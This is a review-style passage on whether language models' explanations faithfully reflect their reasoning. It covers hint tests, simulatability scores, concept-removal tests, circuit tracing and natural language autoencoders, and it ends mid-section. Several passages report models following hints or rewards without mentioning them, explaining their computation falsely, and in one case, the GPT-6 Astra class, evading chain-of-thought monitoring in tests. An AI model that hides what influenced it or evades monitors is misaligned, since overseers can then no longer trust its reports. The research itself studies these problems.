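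Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short text has to omit most of a model's calculation. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Letting models write more also raised the share of chains of thought that mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings.

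This is a fair objection to calling everything else in such a text false. But the omitted hint changed the answer, and someone who doesn't know about it will wrongly expect the same answer without it. Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation can leave out most of the calculation, but require it to include every critical cause. These explanations still fail that standard, which is close to causal accuracy.

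### Hint tests on newer models

A hint test is informative only when the hint changes the model's answer. If a model ignores every hint, researchers cannot tell whether its explanation would have mentioned one that influenced it. Anthropic gave this reason in 2025 when it reported that such tests no longer worked on its recent models.

Redwood Research found that this was an overstatement when it tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and all of them still followed some hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, chose a wrong option 24% of the time when a black square had marked the chosen option in earlier examples. The newer Claude models followed hints less often than those in the 2025 study. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them, but OpenAI releases only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left the hints out.

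Researchers also have fewer usable questions when they test better models. A correct hint can change an answer only if the model would otherwise have been wrong, and most models had only 14 to 63 such questions on one of the two tests. The shortage matters because all thirty models acknowledged correct hints less often than wrong ones, with a median gap of 34 points. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes get a question right on a second attempt without using the hint. When Redwood excluded those questions, the gap fell to 19 points.

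*Beyond What They Say* (2026) tested some of the smaller models available in late 2026 on questions about images. It counted only questions the model had answered correctly without a misleading cue.

| Model | Task | Questions | Followed the cue and mentioned it | Followed the cue silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | BLINK | 22 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Polygons | 34 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | COCO | 48 | 0 | 0 |
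| Claude Haiku 5.5 | BLINK | 21 | 15 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Polygons | 36 | 13 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | COCO | 49 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Polygons | 42 | 20 | 0 |

The samples are small and the procedures differed, so the paper does not rank the models. Even for GPT-6 Luna alone, the results range from following nearly every cue without mentioning it to following none. A single acknowledgement rate for a model would hide this variation.

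Good behaviour on hint tests may also not extend to other questions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 points on questions with planted hints but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Their test uses the same idea as the simulatability tests on people, but with other language models as the observers, and it does not depend on misleading the model.

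The study used 1,000 pairs of nearly identical cases from each of seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age or type of chest pain. The model under test answered a yes-or-no question about the first case, such as whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second case, first without the explanation and then with it. Both cases came from real data, which avoids the impossible combinations of features that invented cases can contain.

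Their measure, *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%, so

NSG = (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 ≈ 0.347

The explanations reduced errors from 275 to about 180 in every 1,000 predictions. An NSG of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and a negative value would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

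All 18 models in the study had a positive NSG, ranging from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for one of the Gemma 3 models. Larger models had a higher NSG within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the leading commercial models. The short explanations that models wrote for users helped the predictors more than their chains of thought, which were over five times as long.

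NSG varied widely by topic. It was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Some models' explanations of their moral choices were worse than no explanation, with an NSG of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the four men, although its stated principle implied continuing straight. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

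Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if, after reading it, all five predictors get the second case wrong. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases in the ten models for which they list results. These figures include cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation, and some in which the model answers inconsistently. Repeated trials with two models suggest that inconsistency accounts for a minority of the failures.

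In general, the explanations did not seem to hide social bias. In predictions of income, highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age changed. Models may have difficulty describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

### Explanations written by other models

An explanation might help a predictor only because it discusses the case sensibly. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. The table shows the results for the three best models in each family.

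| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations consistently helped predict its answers better than another model's explanations did, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answered that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's emphasised salary, rank, age and education. In a second case, the employee had been there longer and had more education. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's new answer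 when given its own explanation, and all five got it wrong when given Claude's.

The table also shows that another model's explanation delivered between 88% and 95% of the gain. That model has no access to the calculation it is explaining, though it may describe it correctly by luck or because the two models learned similar habits from similar data. Most of the gain therefore does not require self-knowledge.

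Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors, which too often expected the model's answer to change. When the answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Almost any sensible list of reasons might reduce this error by suggesting that the original answer did not depend on a single detail. More accurate predictors benefited less. NSG, calculated from the predictors' accuracy figures, was about 34% for Qwen3-32B and about 23% for Gemini 3 Flash.

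The small remaining advantage is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information specific to the model, but weaker evidence that the model observed how it reached its answer. A model that has learned to treat length of service as important may weigh it when answering and mention it when explaining, without any record of the first process guiding the second. The explanation would then describe the model's usual behavior accurately and help predict it, but could be wrong about a case where the model behaved differently.

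*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example of prediction without description. Language models were asked to predict the outputs of text classifiers. As in Hase and Bansal's tests on people, the classifier was right half the time, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 0.5. On several datasets, predictors scored above 0.7 with no explanation and no examples of the classifier's answers. Explanations usually added little, probably because the predictors mostly solved the task themselves.

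The researchers then replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class 0", so that the predictors would have to use the explanations. The most successful explanation just revealed which name belonged to which label, and contained nothing about how the classifier made its decisions. Mayne and colleagues' predictors already knew what the answers meant, so this shortcut cannot account for their results. But it shows that an explanation can improve predictions just by giving information about the test.

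### Removing the reasons a model cites

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested whether each reason a model gives made a difference to its answer. They gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with five options, and asked for an answer and the key clinical concepts behind it. They then deleted one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. An explanation's score is

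number of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer / number of cited concepts

Overall, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

Redundant clues may explain part of this. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model can use all of them and still give the same answer when one is missing. The clues would be strongest on easy questions, which models usually get right. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that this redundancy can make the score too low, and recommend removing several concepts at once.

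The score can also be too high, because models sometimes change their answers even when the question's meaning stays the same. When asked the same question ten times, the models gave a consistent answer in 73% to 96% of runs, depending on the model. Bolla and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question three times without changing its meaning. The table compares how often answers changed after a rewording and after the removal of a cited concept.

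| Model | Answer changed when a cited concept was removed | Answer changed when the question was reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a supposed reason for it. The two rates are not perfectly comparable, because rewording alters the whole text and may have lost some details. But instability could explain why scores were higher for incorrect answers and for questions on which a model's answers varied, since an unstable answer may change whatever the researchers delete.

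In the paper's worked example, a model diagnosed a newborn with DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and the researchers counted "DiGeorge syndrome" as a cited concept whose removal changed the answer. But the case description mentions the baby's jaw, palate and heart and never names the syndrome, so it is unclear what they removed.

Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. The low overlap is less striking given that a single model's own lists overlapped by only 3% to 13% when it answered the same question repeatedly, perhaps partly because it phrased the same concept differently each time.

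The study gives good reason not to assume that every concept on such a list was decisive, but 23.3% is not a reliable estimate of how many were. The result is also consistent with the positive results for prediction, because the two tests measure different things. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease whenever a patient has at least two of three signs, and explains its answer by stating this rule. If the patient has all three signs, removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so the explanation scores 0 out of 3. But a reader can still use the rule to predict the model's answer for every other patient.

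Conversely, an explanation that cites only "the patient's age" may score a perfect 1 out of 1 but, like a heat map, leave the reader to guess whether age made the answer more or less likely.

The studies also used different tasks and models. Mayne and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about short descriptions and replaced one realistic value with another, while Bolla and colleagues deleted information from long cases with five possible answers. Even with the favourable result, many explanations could still be bad, since the predictors predicted about 18% of GPT-5.2's answers incorrectly after reading its reasons.

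### When prediction is enough

*Self-CTRL* (2026) judges explanations by whether they help predict behaviour. In its example, a model explains that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a bad policy, but if the explanation is accurate, an auditor can work out which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will accept, without knowing how the network detects the word.

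People who want to avoid a particular mistake may not need to know about the model's internal process either. Karvonen and colleagues investigated why the model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. They suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. They explain which change to the question alters the answer and do not claim to describe the model's internal calculation, but a programmer can still use their explanation to get a better answer.

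Someone contesting a decision needs to know what caused it, and an explanation that helps people predict a model's answers may omit that cause. Suppose that gender changes a model's answer in 2% of cases, and its explanations describe everything else correctly but never mention gender. People could use these explanations to predict the answer correctly 98% of the time, but the explanations would omit the reason that matters to those with grounds for complaint. Test cases taken from real data may also lack the combinations of features that would expose the problem, just as the wolf classifier's training photographs included no huskies on snow.

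Safety monitoring is harder still, because a model's explanations might conceal what it is doing. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and left open whether their results would hold for models that did. OpenAI found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade its monitoring of their chains of thought, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. The company concluded that auditors also need methods that do not depend on what a model writes about its reasoning.

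## Tracing a two-step answer inside a language model

Researchers can examine a model's activations while it answers, and change them to see what happens, rather than rely on what the model writes about its reasoning. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin".

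A person might answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model could have done the same, or it could have memorised a similar sentence from its training data. Either method would produce "Austin", so the answer alone does not show which one the model used.

### A stand-in for the model

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a stand-in to reproduce the model's calculations using 30 million simpler units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it, so a "Texas feature" responds to text about Texas.

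A language model contains attention layers, which move information between words, and other layers that process each word's position separately. The stand-in imitates only the other layers. For each prompt, it copies the attention weights from the original model and treats them as fixed. The imitation is also imperfect, so the researchers add an error term wherever the two differ:

original activation = activation rebuilt from features + error

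The error terms make the totals match, but nobody can interpret them. Their size shows how much of the calculation the features leave out.

The researchers then drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the answer. They removed the weak connections and grouped features with similar meanings by hand. In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". They also found signs of a shortcut operating alongside these two steps.

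### Replacing Texas with California

The graph describes the stand-in, which could produce the same outputs as Claude in a different way. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activations in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

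In the best-known test, the researchers first ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then, in the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". The two-step hypothesis predicts this, because the second step should find the capital of whichever state it receives. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would give no reason to expect Sacramento.

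Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, consider this kind of test the best available standard but point out a weakness. The answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, so if the stand-in had misrepresented the calculation, the effects it predicted would probably not have appeared. But the features that the researchers changed belong to the stand-in, so the test still partly depends on it.

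Some of the supporting evidence is also less independent than it looks, because Lindsey and colleagues held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer. This guarantees that some effects on features in those layers agree with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's final output. They also named and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the names or groups to fit the results.

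The researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. One gap arises because the method copies the model's attention weights. When the model had to give the opposite of "small", an important part of the calculation seemed to change which words the model attended to, and the graph could not show this. The Dallas case is therefore good evidence that a language model can reason in two steps internally, but it does not show how often models do so.

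### Adding one way and explaining another

The same method can show that a model's explanation of its own reasoning is false. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates that the sum is about 92. The other finds the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process, so its explanation need not match its calculation.

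Both accounts predict the right answer to any ordinary sum, but they predict different answers when a researcher changes part of the computation. Suppose a researcher replaced "6 plus 9" with "1 plus 2" inside the model and left the rough estimate alone. If the model carried digits, it would no longer have a 1 to carry and would answer 83. If it combined a rough estimate with a last digit, it would answer 93, the number near 92 that ends in 3.

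Lindsey and colleagues ran a related test on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of publication, the model in effect added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, and the feature for "6 plus 9" was active again. Replacing it with the feature for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The "6 plus 9" feature therefore helps determine the last digit even when the text contains no explicit sum.

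### Interchange interventions

In an *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, a researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checks how the output changes. Beforehand, the researcher writes down a simple algorithm the network might be using and works out how the output should change if it is.

Suppose a network adds three numbers perfectly, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores the result in a certain state, and then adds the third. The researcher runs it on two sets of numbers:

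| Run | Inputs | Sum of first two | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be changed | 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 9 |
| To copy from | 6, 1, 5 | 7 | 12 |

If the researcher copies the state from the second run into the first, and the state stores the sum of the first two numbers as hypothesized, the network should output 7 + 4 = 11. If the state instead stores the sum of the *last* two numbers, the copied value is 1 + 5 = 6, and the network should output 2 + 6 = 8. The test can therefore distinguish between the two orders of addition, even though both give the same answer to every ordinary sum.

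The underlying theory, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed for neural networks, is called *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match each of its variables to a part of the network, and changing a variable has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. Because real networks rarely match perfectly, researchers measure

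interchange intervention accuracy = swaps with the output the algorithm predicts / swaps tried

If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, the correct hypothesis in the example scores 100%. The wrong one scores about 7%, because its prediction is correct only when the first and third numbers change by the same amount between the two runs. Ordinary accuracy would be 100% for both.

An explanation therefore scores higher on this measure when it is accurate about the causal role of the network's intermediate steps as well as its inputs. Applying the measure also requires a hypothesis to test, and a large network has a huge number of states that could correspond to each variable in the hypothesis.

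### Four criteria for a mechanistic explanation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count an explanation as mechanistic only if it is about the model itself, refers to real entities, describes a causal mechanism and is falsifiable. They do not claim that other explanations are worthless.

An explanation is *model-level* if it covers the neural network but not the system around it, which may choose words from the network's output, use tools or write out a chain of thought. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this condition only as a description of how the field happened to develop. They acknowledge that people usually deal with whole systems, whose behaviour may be hard to work out from the network alone.

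An explanation is *ontic* if the things it mentions exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine someone explaining that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation describes a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. They argue that explanations of neural networks can be ontic by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not roughly true. In their version, if an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations layer by layer, and interventions confirm that those activations represent something, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation did not roughly describe what was there.

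A *causal-mechanistic* explanation traces the steps from cause to effect without gaps. For example, a heated metal rod expands because its atoms vibrate more and move further apart. The law that all metals expand when heated covers the rod but leaves out this mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want people to be able to trust a model because of its reasons as well as its record. An investor who suspects that an AI has aims of its own may take little comfort from its past success in recommending stocks. They add that a model has too many possible inputs for any description of its behaviour to cover them all, so a description without a mechanism is likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions.

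Finally, an explanation is *falsifiable* if it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. In their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) follow the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. They also want explanations to be hard to vary. If researchers can add an exception after every failed prediction, the explanation's success means little.

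Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define a stricter form of faithfulness, *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations at each layer. Behavioural faithfulness requires only the same outputs. The explanation "It adds the first two numbers, then the third" is behaviourally faithful to both of the adding networks described earlier, but explanatorily faithful to only one.

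The Dallas explanation is about the model and is clearly falsifiable, since the model might not have answered "Sacramento". Its causal chain has gaps at the error terms and the copied attention weights. The hardest condition to assess is whether the Texas features are real parts of Claude. The successful swap is evidence that they are, but the no-miracles argument is only as strong as the tests behind it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves suggest that current statistical tests may be much too weak.

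### Interventions that use a dormant pathway

An intervention can produce the predicted output by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show how this can happen when researchers replace only part of an activation. Researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to one direction *v* in the space of possible activations, and copy only the component along that direction. If *a* and *b* are the activations on two inputs and *v* has length 1, copying from *a* into *b* gives

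b + (v · a − v · b) v

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and its values on two inputs are *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (−1, 0). The first number differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second can change the output but is 0 for both inputs. Copying either number alone from one activation to the other therefore leaves the output unchanged.

Now let *v* be the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. The difference v · a − v · b is √2, so the new activation is

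(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, although it was 0 for both inputs, and the output changes. The intervention has switched on a *dormant pathway* through a difference between the inputs that the network does not use. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the network uses the diagonal direction to tell the inputs apart.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, which had to complete sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops just before naming the person John gave some milk to. The answer is "Mary", because the sentence has already mentioned John twice and Mary only once. Earlier research had shown that the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second at the start of the sentence. Makelov and colleagues used an automated search to find a direction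 for this information inside the eighth of the layers that process each position separately, and another in the *residual stream*, a running total to which every layer adds its output.

They then copied activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names at the start. The table gives the percentage of predictions that flipped to the other name.

| What they copied | Inside the layer | Residual stream |
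|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 0.0% | 54.8% |
| One direction | 4.2% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without a part that has almost no effect by itself | 0.2% | 63.1% |

Inside the layer, the effect almost vanished when the researchers removed a part of the direction that should not have mattered, as expected if the effect came from a dormant pathway. In the residual stream, removing a nearly inert part lowered the effect by about 12 percentage points, but most of it remained, so the model probably does use that direction. Finding such a part is therefore not enough to discredit a direction, and researchers have to judge how much of the effect depends on it.

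By this measure, the misleading effect was small to begin with, at 4.2% of predictions. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless argue that dormant pathways should be common in language models. They think these pathways could explain why editing a model's parameters can give it a new "fact" even when the edited parameters did not store the old one. They want evidence beyond the change in output, such as which later parts of the network use the direction, but they do not reject interventions in general.

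The Dallas test is less prone to this problem than an automated search for any direction that produces the desired answer, because the California features came from a real run on the Oakland sentence and the researchers knew where those features fitted in the graph. But Lindsey and colleagues sometimes had to activate features unusually strongly. To make the model give synonyms instead of opposites, for example, they used six times the natural level. Activation that strong could switch on pathways that are normally dormant.

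### Several explanations of one network

Even if an intervention works through the usual pathway, another explanation may fit the results equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two studies of the same algorithmic task, by Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024. Both appeared to explain the same model validly, but they proposed contradictory mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that several *circuits*, the sets of components that researchers identify as carrying out a task, can also fit the same evidence.

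Networks often contain more than one way to reach an answer, as with the shortcut in the Dallas case. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), warns against calling a set of components "the mechanism" just because changing them changes the output. Such an experiment shows that the change is enough to alter the answer, but not that the components are necessary or that no others could do the same. Researchers can learn more by restoring a component's normal activation in a disrupted run to see whether the right answer returns, and by disrupting it in a normal run to see whether the answer is lost.

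Another difficulty is deciding how to match an algorithm's variables to a network's activations. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers can make almost any algorithm fit if they don't restrict this mapping. In the addition example, suppose the examined state stores all three inputs, 2, 3 and 4. A sufficiently flexible mapping could add the 2 and 3 itself, making the state appear to represent 5. To change this 5 to 7, the mapping could replace the 2 with a 4, and the network would output 11, as predicted.

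The same trick works for the rival hypothesis that the network first adds the last two numbers. To change their sum from 7 to 6, the mapping could replace the 4 with a 3, and the network would output 8. Both hypotheses would get perfect scores because the mapping does the intermediate addition. A good result would therefore be weak evidence of what the network had learned, as with heat maps that look the same for untrained networks.

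Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple mappings, such as a single direction, but then they have to assume that networks store concepts in that simple form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about sparse autoencoders, which rely on the assumption that a model represents concepts as directions and uses only a few at a time. They think every method needs some assumption of this kind. A high score for interchange interventions is therefore evidence for an algorithm only if the restrictions on the mapping are reasonable.

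### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues think many disputes about mechanisms arise because researchers claim more than their evidence supports. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of questions, which goes from correlation to intervention to counterfactuals. Evidence that answers a question at one level does not necessarily answer one at the next.

In a hypothetical example of correlation, a probe reads the activations at a model's twelfth layer and correctly predicts whether a text is positive or negative 92% of the time. This shows that the layer contains information about sentiment, but the model may not use it. If it doesn't, removing that information would not affect the output.

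One example of an intervention uses the sentences about Mary and John. A researcher replaces the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between words, with the output that head produces when the names are swapped. If the model's answer changes, the head affects the answer in the sentences tested. The result does not show that the head is the only mechanism involved, or that it has the same role in other sentences.

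A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened on a particular occasion. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". One counterfactual claim is that it would have answered "Rome" if its fifth-layer activation had been the one it produces for the Colosseum. Joshi and colleagues argue that deciding whether this is true requires a causal model that specifies what else stays the same, which activation patching does not provide.

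This requirement makes more sense for claims about concepts than for claims about individual activations. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, a network can process the same input again with one activation changed and everything else the same. If its calculations involve no randomness, the second run shows what would have happened after that change. But to say what Claude would have answered if it had not represented Texas, researchers also need to know which activations represent Texas and what should replace them, and they cannot learn that from the second run.

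The Dallas experiment is therefore evidence that replacing one group of features with another changed this model's answer to this prompt from "Austin" to "Sacramento". It is weaker evidence that the replaced features are the model's concept of Texas, and very little evidence of how language models answer geography questions in general.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often researchers claim more than their evidence supports. In about 54% of the claims they could score, the wording could suggest a stronger conclusion than the method supported. For example, researchers commonly wrote that a model "encodes" something when the experiment had shown only that a probe could extract it. Language models did most of the classification and agreed only moderately about how strong each claim was. The count also didn't include qualifications elsewhere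 in a paper, and some phrases, such as "the circuit", may have been shorthand for the circuit the researchers had found. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims flagged only for conventional phrases like this, the figure fell to 47%.

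## Descriptions of a model's internal state in plain English

Tracing the Dallas answer took a specially trained stand-in for the model and a lot of manual work on one sentence. In May 2026 Anthropic published a faster way to study activations, the *natural language autoencoder*, which turns an activation into a few short passages of English. People with no training in interpretability can read these descriptions, so they may believe them without checking.

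### From an activation to text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with three copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the *verbaliser*, receives an activation at a point in its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it. The third, the *reconstructor*, reads only those passages and outputs an estimate of the original activation.

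Training adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor together to make the estimate more accurate. If *h* is the original activation, *z* the text and AR(*z*) the reconstructor's estimate, training reduces the loss

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where the bars and the square mean that the differences between the two lists of numbers are squared and added up. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

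FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always returning *h̄* gives an average error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's average error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Neither formula requires the text to be readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. The researchers discouraged this by first training both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of a given text. A penalty then kept the verbaliser's writing close to that style. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The score fell only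 slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Editing a description to change the output

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break, before it wrote the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

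They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into two activations, and the researchers added the difference, *Δ*, to the model's real activation at the line break:

new activation = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was high enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

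The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change may only have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told the model that it would receive a reward for even numbers, then asked for a random odd number. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's internal state and added the resulting difference to that state, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

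### Unexpected replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions of its internal state mentioned Russian before anything in the prompt obviously suggested it. The prompt later mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In the five such conversations they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model began writing in it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

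The researchers suspected that the model had learned to guess users' native languages from faint clues. This could happen if some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

The discovery is good evidence of where the behaviour came from, but weaker evidence that the model believed its user was Russian, the interpretation given in the descriptions. A verbaliser could also write about Russian speakers if the model's state represented only the language of the coming reply.

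### Invented details

Many descriptions contain false details. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were right more often than specific ones. They also found that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words, so they recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes.

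In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. They used a language model to split each autoencoder's descriptions into separate claims and compare them with the source text. The text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims, depending on the autoencoder. The descriptions were still informative, because a language model that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

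One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description instead gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but two of the surnames resemble the real one, so they may still have helped the reconstructor.

These percentages may overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation. For example, at the line break in the couplet, the text does not yet contain the word "rabbit", so a claim that the next line will end with it could count as unsupported even though it is right about the model.

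The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training for the Claude models. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made the descriptions substantially more accurate by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they applied the reward throughout training, however, the descriptions became vague. The reward also covers only claims that someone can check against the text, which excludes most claims about the model's reasoning.

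### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even an excellent reconstruction would not show that a description is a true explanation. Text that identifies the activation is enough for the reconstructor, but an explanation must also state what the activation does. They imagine a state active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and compare three ways of completing its description. The last column of the table below shows what a reader of each description might expect if researchers suppressed the state.

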